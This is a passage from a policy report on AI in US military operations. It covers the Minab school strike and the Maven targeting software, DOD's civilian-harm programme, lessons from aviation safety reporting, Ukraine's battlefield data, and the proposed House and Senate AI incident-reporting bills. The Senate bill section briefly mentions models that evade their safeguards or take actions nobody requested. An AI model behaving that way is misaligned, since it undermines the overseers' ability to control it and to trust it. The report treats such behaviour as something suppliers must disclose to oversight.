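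Bloomberg's sources said that Maven failed to flag the problem, while CNN's said that the targeting software gave warnings and commanders bypassed them. Both could be true if the software warned that the files were old but staff were hoping for a more sophisticated alert, such as one that the images did not look like a naval base. Engineers need to improve the software if it gave no warning, but if commanders dismissed its warnings, DOD needs a rule about who may do that and what they must record.

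With a complete incident record, investigators could run the Minab file through the same version of Maven and see whether it raised an alert, which would do much to settle this question. Central Command may have kept such a record but has not said so.

This question had come up before Minab. In early 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in the Middle East, the first time the US military had said so about particular strikes. According to Airwars, DOD later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes.

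### The civilian-protection office and its missing database

DOD had been trying for several years to build records of civilian harm that might have helped. In 2021 its inspector general found that Central Command's records of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions, and that the command could not develop proper lessons without complete records. RAND found that commands kept strike data on separate spreadsheets. In August 2022 DOD responded with a 133-step action plan, which included a single data platform where every command would record civilian harm, and the lessons from it, in the same format.

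The platform never came into service. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Army had finished three of five trial versions before it stopped paying for the work. The inspector general says the platform was on track for first use in October 2025, but also reports that testers had found it unusable, with serious data management problems. It might therefore have been late or poor even with continued funding. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required DOD to set up, now lacks the tool it was to use for three of its nine legal purposes.

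The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff also fell by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Erfan. In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing the centre or sharply shrinking it. By April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision, but commands had acted as if he had approved the cuts. An official at one command said that it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The committee that ran the programme had not met since December 2024. At its height the centre had 40 civilian staff and had given basic training to 212 people from military commands and other agencies, according to The Intercept (2026).

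The full team might have noticed the school if someone had asked it to check the target list well before the war. If checking one target against fresh images and public maps takes two hours, checking a thousand would take 2,000 hours, which is five weeks for ten people and almost a year for one. Ten specialists could not have checked the whole list in the last few days before the war, but they could have done it earlier, since much of the list had existed for years. The public accounts don't show whether the old team ever checked standing target lists in this way.

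The programme also had faults before anyone cut it. Its committee waited until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each step, and an official told the inspector general that the data used to track progress was incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff never set minimum standards for investigating civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to check. In 2024 GAO reported that some officials did not know what would count as an improvement. DOD rejected GAO's recommendation to set measures of improvement.

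DOD's leaders received a written warning before the war, in a draft that the inspector general sent them on 30 September 2025, five months before Minab. Officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands had said that the cuts made failed strikes and civilian casualties more likely. Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for policy, replied in December that the department was obeying the law, partly because the centre still had full-time staff, and that it did not need a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff answered in January that it could not speed up its five-phase lessons-learned process without risking the quality of the lessons.

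The final version of the evaluation came out in May, with both recommendations unresolved. The inspector general concludes that DOD "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* treats this as a finding that DOD is breaking the law, which is stronger than the inspector general's wording. The fieldwork ended in September 2025, so the evaluation is evidence about the programme before the war, not about Minab itself.

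### An investigation that few people could read

The US military assesses the damage from a strike in up to three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its target and what it damaged. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, use all available images and intelligence to determine what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Cohen reported for CNN in July (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that staff had finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike, and that the findings pointed to US responsibility. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage.

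Cohen's sources disagreed about why the third stage was not carried out. A US official said that an independent investigation had replaced it because the case needed a body with no part in the strike. That is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the faulty information and would have been reviewing its own work. Another source said that the two could have run side by side, and that leaders were in "damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. Those events may or may not explain the decision on Minab, but they give analysts a reason to be careful.

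Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what the independent investigators learned from interviewing service members involved in the strike, so that only a handful of officers could see it. The official's argument does not explain this restriction. American commanders were still choosing targets in Iran from the same databases. Legal investigators often restrict testimony to keep witnesses from coordinating their stories and to protect people who may face charges. But a one-line warning that the databases might list schools as bases could have helped commanders without revealing who had approved the Minab strike.

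The investigators submitted a first version of their report in April, and Central Command kept it. The US official told Cohen that the delay was needed to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By that account, people outside the command have to wait longer for findings when the failures are more widespread.

### What Central Command changed, and who has heard about it

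Central Command made changes without waiting for the report to be published. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. Palantir said the new checks look for errors "that human review missed".

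Erfan treats the upgrade as a tacit admission by Palantir. It shows that the software could have made such checks, or similar ones, and that nobody had asked or paid for them in time, but not that Palantir had promised them.

The changes address the right problem, because software can compare thousands of entries with recent images and public maps in the time a specialist needs for a few. But Maven cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases. If it flags a building as a school, a person still has to change the entry. Until then, any command that uses the database without Maven's checks will still find the building listed as a naval base. The analyst's 2019 note also failed to get the entry changed.

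Nobody has published how well the new checks work. An audit of a few hundred randomly chosen entries would show how many of the wrong ones Maven flags and how many correct ones it flags by mistake. False alarms matter as much as missed errors, because if Maven flags a third of all targets, commanders in a hurry will learn to click past the alerts, as CNN's sources say they did in February.

Because the Maven office took part, other commands could receive the new checks in a software update without reading about Minab. That would be faster than JLLIS, but the update would include only the part of the lesson that fits into Maven, not the advice to look for errors in the databases. The published accounts mention no other command or ally that has received the findings. Cohen's sources said DOD and Central Command were using special classification powers to withhold even basic planning details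 that the services used to share.

Congress had not received DOD's report on the strike by mid-July, when lawmakers publicly demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months. On 23 October, almost eight months after the strike, DOD had still not published it.

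## Where have armed forces learned well from operational data?

Central Command let only a few officers see what witnesses had told the Minab investigators. Military aviation faces the same conflict after every serious crash, between protecting witnesses and telling other crews the cause before they fly again. American forces handle it by running two separate investigations. They also collect data on flights that end safely, which is the closest parallel to the routine monitoring that AI systems need.

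### Two investigations of one crash

After a serious accident, one team looks for the cause to prevent further accidents, while a separate legal team collects evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims and possible discipline. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) provides for both investigations and gives the services five working days to send new accident data to a central system.

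Under the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), the safety team may promise witnesses that it will keep their statements confidential and use them only to prevent accidents. A pilot can then admit that she misread an instrument, or guess at a cause, without giving evidence to a prosecutor. The legal team has to question her again, and she can refuse to incriminate herself. Both teams can use the wreckage and the flight recordings, because the promise covers only testimony.

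Before Minab, officers reportedly bypassed the software's warnings. Under a similar arrangement, they could have explained why in confidence, while lawyers worked from the software's logs. The safety team could have told other commands what to check without naming anyone.

Confidentiality can also delay repairs. The safety team's privileged findings can reach contractors, Congress and foreign forces only through special procedures, so the engineers who could fix a fault may have to wait to learn its cause.

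### Accidents, hazards and ordinary flights

The services sort accidents, which they call mishaps, into classes by severity. In the Army, Class A covers any accident that kills or permanently disables someone or causes more than $2.5 million in damage, and the scale runs down to Class E. Analysts divide the number of accidents by the hours flown to get an accident rate, which a database of free-text lessons cannot provide.

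The US Army recorded 15 Class A flight accidents in the 2024 financial year, or 1.90 per 100,000 flight hours, its highest rate since 2007, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The Army also found that its pilots' average flying experience had fallen by 300 hours in a decade. That does not prove that inexperience caused the accident rate to rise, but it gave the Army something specific to investigate.

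Hazard reports cover problems that have not yet caused an accident. An older U.S. Navy instruction requires everyone in naval aviation to report hazards, and to report them to higher authority if they threaten people outside the unit. If drone crews worked under this rule, the brigade with the lorry classifier would have to warn others, not just its next shift.

People may not notice a hazard, however, so DOD also requires the services to analyse recordings of ordinary flights. The Department of Defense's *Aviation Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Programs* (2017) describes how analysts regularly download the data, establish what a normal flight looks like and search for departures from it. They send the trends to the people responsible for training, maintenance and engineering. After a change, they use the same data to check whether it worked, a step the lessons-learned programmes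 often skipped.

Commanders may not use these data to punish a pilot or downgrade her qualifications, unless she intentionally disregarded safety or lied. Ordering extra training does not count as punishment. An official called a gatekeeper may ask the crew what happened but must keep their names out of the analysis. The same protection covers reports submitted to a voluntary self-reporting programme. In the U.S. Air Force version, staff remove names from each report, enter it in the service's safety database for someone to resolve, and post its progress on a scoreboard.

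Military flying has become far safer. The US Air Force had about 44 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 1947 and has usually had fewer than two since the early 1990s. Part of the fall in the recorded rate comes from DOD raising the cost threshold for major (Class A) accidents several times. Nobody can say how much came from investigations and reporting, because engines, simulators and weather forecasts also improved greatly. Nobody could separate the causes of the Army's friendly-fire improvement at Fort Irwin either.

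### The Osprey's gearbox

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps has 348 of them, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29, and one joint office manages the programme. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 people.

An Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing all eight people aboard. In *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress, Moldafsky (2026) reported that the Osprey's joint program office had not shared what it learned from earlier risk assessments of the gearbox that drives the rotors. This gave the services less chance to change their guidance and training. It is unclear whether a warning would have saved the crew, because the assessments might not have led to an instruction that fitted what happened that day.

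In a 2017 instruction, DOD told the services to set up ways of sharing flight-safety information, especially if they flew the same aircraft. Yet from 2020 to 2025 the Osprey programme held no joint conference on flying the aircraft and handling emergencies. Each service changed its own procedures, and the others did not readily hear about the changes.

Sharing information would not have been enough, because many risks were already known but unresolved. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted 28 unresolved risks specific to the aircraft, with a median age of about nine years. Some needed costly engineering, and the services disagreed about priorities. Defense One (2025) reported that the programme had fixed some problems but that more serious ones with the airframe remained. Crews also complained of overworked mechanics and too little flying practice. The joint office ruled these complaints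 out of scope because each service manages its own people. As a result, nobody assessed them as risks to the aircraft.

The programme's defenders dispute how dangerous the Osprey is. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that programme staff told GAO the aircraft's complex parts are so expensive that damage pushes accidents into a higher class. SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025) puts the Marine Osprey's ten-year accident rate at about 3.4 per 100,000 hours, in the middle of the range for the Corps' aircraft. GAO counted Class A and Class B accidents together, which includes those with at least $600,000 of damage, and got rates of 8.58 for 2015 to 2022 and 13.93 for the next two years. Counting by cost can distort comparisons between aircraft, but it does not explain why one service's warnings failed to reach another.

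DOD accepted all five of GAO's recommendations in December 2025. In July 2026 all five were still open.

### Close calls over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac on Route 4, a charted route with a maximum height of 200 feet. At that height over the eastern shoreline, a helicopter would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner approaching runway 33.

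NTSB's investigators found plenty of earlier warnings, in separate systems that different organisations could see.

| Source | Close calls between airliners and helicopters near the airport | Who had the data |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and a data-sharing programme run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA and the sharing programme |
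| Airliners' collision-avoidance computers | 78 orders to climb, descend or level off, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines and the sharing programme |
| Radar tracks | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile and 400 feet, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA and the sharing programme |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

Most of the 15,214 passes were probably uneventful, since pilots may legally fly that close if they can see the other aircraft. But in 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the board that close encounters had no standard definition and that initial estimates of their number conflicted.

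Investigators found little fear of punishment in the Army unit, but nobody they interviewed had filed a near-miss report. Pilots mostly mentioned problems to an officer after landing. In the year before the crash, the brigade's safety manager received five near-miss reports from the battalion, three of them about collisions with wildlife. An inspection two months before the crash rated the battalion's safety management 94 percent compliant.

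Radar data for the 13 months up to the collision show that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on that stretch of Route 4 went above the height limit at least once. The pilots may not have known they were too high, and if their altimeters read low, they had no reason to report it. The NTSB thinks that analysing the Army's own flight data would probably have exposed the problem, and might have drawn attention to errors in the Black Hawk's altimeters.

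The Army was not doing this analysis, although DOD required it. An Army official testified that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had turned down the Army's requests to fund it. The Army examined Black Hawk recordings only for maintenance.

The FAA had far more data and also missed the danger. Its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. The airport also ranked a reassuring 114th of 257 for collision-avoidance orders per flight, but the ranking combined all traffic at each airport, which hid the danger on one helicopter route. Pooling reports makes a rare fault easier to find only if analysts can still separate them by place and type of use.

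The Air Current describes an incident on 24 May 2013 that was nearly identical to the collision, in which an airliner approaching the same runway narrowly avoided a helicopter. Controllers then formed a working group, which proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. Nothing happened, and members recalled that senior FAA managers did not explain why. The group later asked to mark danger spots on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because it used "hotspots" for ground traffic. The FAA removed that stretch of the route from the charts 44 days after the collision.

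Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airliner's collision warning. When one civilian operator found out, it changed its procedures without needing new technology or punishment, though this is a single example.

### Ukraine's drone footage

Ukraine collects battlefield data on a much larger scale, and mainly to improve its weapons. Its drones film terrain, vehicles, soldiers and strikes, while acoustic and electronic sensors collect other data. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, describes footage of a soldier jumping aside and a driver swerving to escape a drone. Some of the data goes into Delta, a military network that combines information from many units and uses AI to detect targets.

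Ukraine's ePoints scheme rewards units for sending in records of their strikes. A unit uploads a video, officials verify the hit, and the unit earns points to spend on drones and other equipment. The government sets the points for each kind of target and changes them as priorities shift. A unit that needs more drones therefore has a reason to keep its footage, which the American brigades whose drives were wiped did not have.

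In March 2026, Ukraine's cabinet opened this battlefield data to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners for training AI (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data*, 2026). Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said they could train models on a special platform without receiving sensitive data (The Star, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). In August, the OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026) reported that domestic defence companies had received access to a training platform called Avengers Labs.

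In an arrangement like this, a company brings its model to the data instead of taking the data away. The lorry brigade could do the same with its secret files, although a model can memorise parts of its training data and take them with it when it leaves. The terms for allies are less clear. DW describes an online portal with direct access to more than two million hours of drone footage, which is hard to reconcile with the minister's account unless the portal holds only footage that officials have already cleared. Ukraine hopes to get better AI for its own forces in return, but the published accounts do not specify what a partner must give back.

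Developers also get footage from outside the ministry's platform. The American company Enabled Intelligence offers half a million hours of it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026).

Officials' claims about the quantity of data are plausible. DW reports that more than five terabytes are added each day, and Euromaidan Press reports in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that more than 9,000 drones are in the air. If each drone recorded 15 minutes of video a day at 5 megabits a second, the total would be about five terabytes.

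The evidence on quality is more mixed. Fedorov speaks of millions of annotated images, but more than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders told Euromaidan Press that the quality of battlefield data varies widely. One developer for Ukraine's National Guard said the difficulty was getting enough properly labelled data rather than enough footage. The outlet also found data scattered across databases and units. Outside analysts think Ukraine organises its data better than Russia does, and a German company that trains on combat video praised the results, though it has a commercial interest. None of these accounts measures how much the data reduced any model's errors.

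Ukraine's ePoints system also mainly rewards confirmed hits, so a unit gains little from uploading footage of a flight in which its software mistook a farm lorry for a launcher. Developers may end up with thousands of pictures of real launchers and very few of the objects their model mistakes for them. Ukraine could correct this by rewarding uploads of verified mistakes as well. The two rewards would have to be about equal, or crews might learn to look for errors instead of targets.

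### Which conditions would hold for secret or long-range AI?

Automatic recording should come first. Near Washington, radar recorded thousands of close passes while the Army's reporting system recorded none. On a secret network, a server can save every question and answer automatically. DOD already requires drones over about 55 pounds, including most long-range ones, to have flight-recording capability, unless a service decides that the cost outweighs the benefit. The rule concerns flight data, so DOD would have to add the AI's labels, images and software version. It does not cover small drones like the lorry brigade's.

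Collecting data from long-range weapons is harder because many never come back. A drone could send one 200-kilobyte image and its label before it strikes, which would take under two seconds at 1 megabit a second but almost three minutes at 10 kilobits a second. Transmitting may also reveal the drone's position. If an enemy jams the link, the record is lost, so the missing records would come disproportionately from flights where something unusual happened.

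Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to report a problem. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (McKenny, 2026) reports that the Army brigade's procedures told crews not to broadcast their position on missions. The NTSB found that broadcasting would not have given the controller a noticeably earlier alert on the night of the collision. Broadcasting does make it easier to identify an aircraft afterwards. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of 366 collision-avoidance orders near the airport. Of these 123, 56 involved helicopters, nearly all of them police or medical, although about four in five flights on the nearby helicopter routes were military. Military helicopters may have triggered fewer orders, or they may have been harder to trace.

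A common format for AI incident records is easy to specify, and every service could fill in the same fields. But a central database has to be as secret as its most secret entry, which would shut out most of the people who could use it. Each unit could instead send up a stripped version with only the model's identifier, how often it was used and how often operators overruled it. Analysts could then spot a change in these figures without seeing the images, and a few people with clearance could look into the cause.

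Protecting people who report is worthwhile, and the House proposal of May 2026 would also protect people who disclose AI incidents. Aviation's rules suit an operator who accepted a wrong label in good faith. They would work less well in a small secret unit, because removing her name does little to hide her identity if only three people were on shift. The Potomac case also suggests that protection alone will not produce reports. The NTSB recommended that the Army ask its pilots why they had not filed any, because nobody had found out.

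The hardest condition to meet is having a body that can order a fix. The Osprey had a joint office and the Potomac controllers had a working group, but neither had enough authority to resolve the risks it knew about. Classified AI makes this harder, because two programmes may use the same model without being allowed to know about each other. Someone with access to both would need the authority to make each install a corrected version, and the money to pay for it.

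Users also need to benefit quickly from the records they keep. A Ukrainian drone unit can use last week's footage to get new drones. A crew that launches a long-range weapon a few times a year has little to gain from keeping careful records, because its members may have changed jobs before anyone retrains the software.

Such rare use also limits what analysts can learn from the records. If a force uses a weapon 100 times a year and its software fails once in 1,000 uses, the force will need about 30 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one failure, even with perfect recording. It can shorten the wait by borrowing aviation's practice of studying ordinary flights. Analysts could run the same software on footage from reconnaissance flights over similar terrain, with no weapon attached, and check 3,000 of its labels, which would take about 50 hours at one minute each. The test would miss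 faults that appear only at the weapon's own speed, height or camera angle, and it would not show how a crew behaves when it has seconds to decide.

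## Would a duty to report AI incidents work?

Two bills before the US Congress in 2026 would require people to report AI failures to DOD. One deals mainly with failures inside the department and the other with its largest suppliers. The effect of either bill would depend on who is there to receive the reports.

### Who watches fielded systems now

DOD had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published that October. EconoTimes' summary of the audit, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, adds that officials thought the true number was probably higher.

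The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes DOD's Responsible AI policy and offers guidance and training, while the services and agencies that use each AI system are supposed to carry the policy out. CDAO's head used to report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but since August 2025 the office has been one level lower, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

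In February 2026, CDAO's Responsible AI Division, whose work includes testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). If those three people only checked AI systems, they could spend about 16 hours a year on each of the 378. A full staff of ten could spend about 53 hours on each. Officials told the auditors that the division was unlikely to fill the empty posts while DOD restructured it.

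Nobody intended the division to monitor every system itself, so it matters more whether the services do. GAO surveyed ten parts of DOD between June and August 2025, including all the main services, and asked each about one AI system. EconoTimes reports that seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after it entered service, and three did not know. Four had not identified any operational risks. Ten systems cannot represent all 378, and the seven were describing a plan, but the three who did not know were officials DOD had picked to answer questions about their system.

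Some of the answers describe obstacles a reporting law would also face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), another summary of the audit, the Marine Corps said DOD's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force said it could not see enough of the data and algorithms in its suppliers' models.

The services also have a forum for sharing information, the Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, such as a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of DOD said they ran into problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was setting up its own oversight and had trouble getting examples from others. The council has since met again but still has no charter that sets its duties or meeting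 schedule. DOD accepted GAO's recommendations to write one and to address the division's staffing, but gave no date for either.

### Fewer testers before fielding

Units have to find in use any problems that testers miss, and DOD has cut its independent testing staff. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within a week. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which reports GAO's findings, says staffing had recovered to 45 by that September.

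The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list because their testing had finished or DOD had cancelled them. But the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to almost four, and the remaining staff told auditors that they now covered weapons outside their background. One of the two directorates the office closed had handled emerging technologies.

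The office's coverage is thinnest among DOD's fastest programmes. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a rapid purchasing route that skips many of the usual steps. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It found no case of this, but having fewer testers would also make such cases harder to find.

The office's loss of senior civilians may matter as much as its overall loss of staff. A letter from Sen. Warren's office (2026) quotes GAO's finding that senior civilians had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Their removal affected how relevant the services thought the office was.

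These cuts also weaken monitoring after fielding. An analyst needs a reliable earlier error rate to tell whether 12 errors in 100 is a deterioration. The testing office keeps much of its data in a repository run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) suggests that Congress consider whether DOD needs its own repository.

Hegseth has defended the general approach: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This has merit, since soldiers are in danger while they wait three years for a better drone. But the trade makes sense only if the faults that testing would have caught are found quickly in service, and that requires the reports the two bills are meant to produce.

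### The House proposal, clause by clause

The more ambitious of the two is a section of H.R. 8800, the House version of the annual defence bill for 2027. A subcommittee draft of May 2026, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a single programme for reporting, tracking, analysing and correcting AI failures across DOD, from development and testing to operations.

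The draft's "covered AI incidents" include unintended harm, near misses, breaches of approved limits and marked losses of performance, so the scrubland classifier's errors could count even when nobody was hurt. A near miss counts only if it could foreseeably have caused significant harm, and a loss of performance counts only if it happens in real or realistic conditions.

People would also have to report covered vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in a system or a "related component" that could affect a mission, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. This could include errors in databases that are not themselves AI. The wrong entry that kept the Minab school on a target list was in a database from the 1980s. Maven drew on such data, so a lawyer could argue that the database was a related component and that the analyst's 2019 note described a vulnerability. Another lawyer could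 argue the opposite, and the draft does not settle the question.

Next, the Secretary of Defense would name an official to receive the reports, standardize them, look for trends and send out alerts. DOD has nobody in this role now. One analyst who sees every service's reports is far more likely to catch a shared fault than four services working alone, so this clause would speed up detection more than any other.

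The official would sort each report by whether it needed a response from one unit, one programme or the whole department. For department-wide cases, the draft requires a written correction plan and proof that any measures in it are in place "before continued operational use". An equivalent rule in 1991 would have stopped Patriot batteries from operating until crews had an instruction to restart them every eight hours. Sending that instruction would have taken a day or so.

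This clause has two weaknesses. First, it requires proof that a measure is in place, but not that it works. GAO closed its recommendations on contractor lessons on much the same basis. Second, only faults in the department-wide category can lead to a system being halted, so an official under pressure from commanders has a reason to classify a serious fault one level down, where the response is whatever the Secretary "considers appropriate".

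The draft borrows from aviation in protecting people who report. DOD could not punish service members, civilian staff, contractors or subcontractors for reporting in good faith. The protection is narrower than the safety privilege that covers witnesses to air accidents. It forbids retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", so if a company reported a fault that breached its contract, DOD could probably still act on the breach. The law firm Wiley warns contractors of this in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*.

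That seems about right for companies. A supplier that could wipe out its liability by filing a report would have little reason to fix anything. It is harder on an operator who accepted a wrong label, because her own report might lead an investigator to the logs that show she did.

The requirements for sharing lessons are less detailed. The programme must "emphasize" spreading lessons "as appropriate" and draw on the practices of existing safety, vulnerability and lessons-learned schemes. Auditors have been identifying problems with lessons-learned schemes for thirty years.

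Congress would receive an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031, with an optional classified annex. The report would list the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, the main trends and the corrections made. It would not have to include how often the systems were used, so a reader could not tell whether a rise in incidents came from worse software or heavier use.

The programme's future is undecided. After the subcommittee's draft, committees, the full House and the negotiators who merge the two chambers' bills could each rewrite or drop it. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as its Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

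### Two other clauses in the same draft

Another section of the subcommittee's draft sets a goal of putting AI systems on DOD's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Testers would then have a month at most, and users would get new versions more often, leaving less time for a rare fault to appear in any one version.

The same section helps in one respect, because it calls for a registry of each model's version history and performance. Incident reports that included the registry's version number would be far easier to group. But the registry would cover only platforms that serve many parts of DOD, such as a department-wide chatbot, so it would not include the brigade's classifier. The only measurement the section requires of CDAO is how quickly models arrive.

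A third section may matter more than either. It gives DOD a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that supports decisions to use force, including the choice of targets. The new policy would have to cover "auditability". Depending on how DOD wrote that part, it could require saving the inputs and outputs of systems like Maven, which the incident programme does not require.

### The Senate bill and the largest suppliers

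A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write them (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Those companies would tell DOD how they secure their models and who has access to the weights and the training process. They would also disclose suspected break-ins and sabotage, along with past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had requested. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still complete and correct.

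For new events, a company would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour, counted from when it discovers that the issue is material.

When the seven-day deadline starts matters more than its length. Suppose a company's staff notice in March that a model sometimes invents the source of an intelligence report. They study the problem, argue about how often it happens, and decide in June that it is material. A report a week later would meet the deadline, but DOD would have kept using the model for three months after staff noticed the problem. Requiring a short first notice of any suspected problem, with the analysis to follow, would remove most of this delay but produce many false alarms.

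The bill's main purpose, as its title shows, is to protect models from spies and saboteurs. Banks told Vincent that he wanted to give the Pentagon the visibility to stop insider threats. The bill is poorly suited to ordinary mistakes, such as a summary that confuses two villages. Its $100 million threshold also leaves out small suppliers. The manufacturer of a lorry classifier would probably never reach it, although its software may be closer to a decision to fire than a chatbot is.

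The bill could add evidence from outside the armed forces. A frontier model may have hundreds of millions of civilian users, and its maker will often see a strange behaviour in civilian use long before an officer encounters it on a secret network. The company currently has no publicly known obligation to pass that information on.

Two civilian proposals would gather similar evidence. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333), from House Science Committee Republicans, describes a voluntary scheme, run by the standards agency NIST, with common definitions and a national database of AI flaws. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Moran's office, would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. DOD could read either collection without revealing anything about its own operations, so this is one of the easiest improvements available. It would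 help only with models that both DOD and civilians use.

### Britain's directive

Britain has relied on an internal directive instead of a law. The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, on dependable AI in defence, in November 2024. It applies throughout a system's life and directs defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

The House draft would concentrate responsibility in one official, whereas the British arrangement spreads it among several. An officer inside the organisation that flies the drones knows the unit and its budget, so she can more easily get a fault corrected, but she is less likely to notice the same fault in another service unless she and her counterparts regularly compare their reports. Britain could add a central analyst without changing the rest of its arrangement, and the United States could add officers in each service. A ministry can quietly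 relax its own directive, while DOD would have to explain itself to Congress every year.

### Which links the bills would repair

The two American bills strengthen different parts of the chain that runs from recording a failure to checking its correction.

| Step | House proposal | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Access to logs, but no duty to make or keep them | Relies on the company's own records |
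| Recognise the failure | Wide definition that includes near misses, but nobody has to check labels against the ground | Left to the company's judgement of what is material |
| Report it | A duty, with protection for the person reporting | Deadlines of 72 hours and seven days |
| Compare reports | One official who analyses trends | DOD hears from several suppliers |
| Find the cause | Access to logs, system data and model information | Companies describe past misbehaviour and security |
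| Send out a correction | Alerts, and a written plan for the worst cases | Voluntary guidance |
| Check that it worked | Proof that the measure is in place | Certification covers the company's information, not the model's performance |

The first row limits what the rest can do. The House draft calls for a mechanism to give analysts "timely access" to logs, but if the ground station overwrote its disk after two days, no logs would be left. The draft also does not specify how analysts would get logs that a contract leaves with the supplier. DOD would have to write a right of access into each new contract and buy that right separately for the old ones.

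In the earlier example, an analyst needed 600 days to be 95 percent sure of seeing a first report. If the House programme raised crews' reporting from 40 to 60 percent and units' sharing from 25 to 90 percent, the wait would fall to about 111 days, by a rough calculation. It would fall to 56 days if the ground stations also recorded every failure instead of half. If the programme raised only reporting, the wait would still be 400 days.

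The 60 percent is a guess, and past reporting rates suggest it may be optimistic. Hospitals reported only a third of the harm events they were required to report, and Marine units once filed fewer than half of their required after-action reports. A legal duty works best when someone can tell who has failed to report, as the Joint Staff could when it compared the reports it received with its calendar of exercises. To do the same, DOD would need a complete list of its AI systems, and its current list is probably incomplete.

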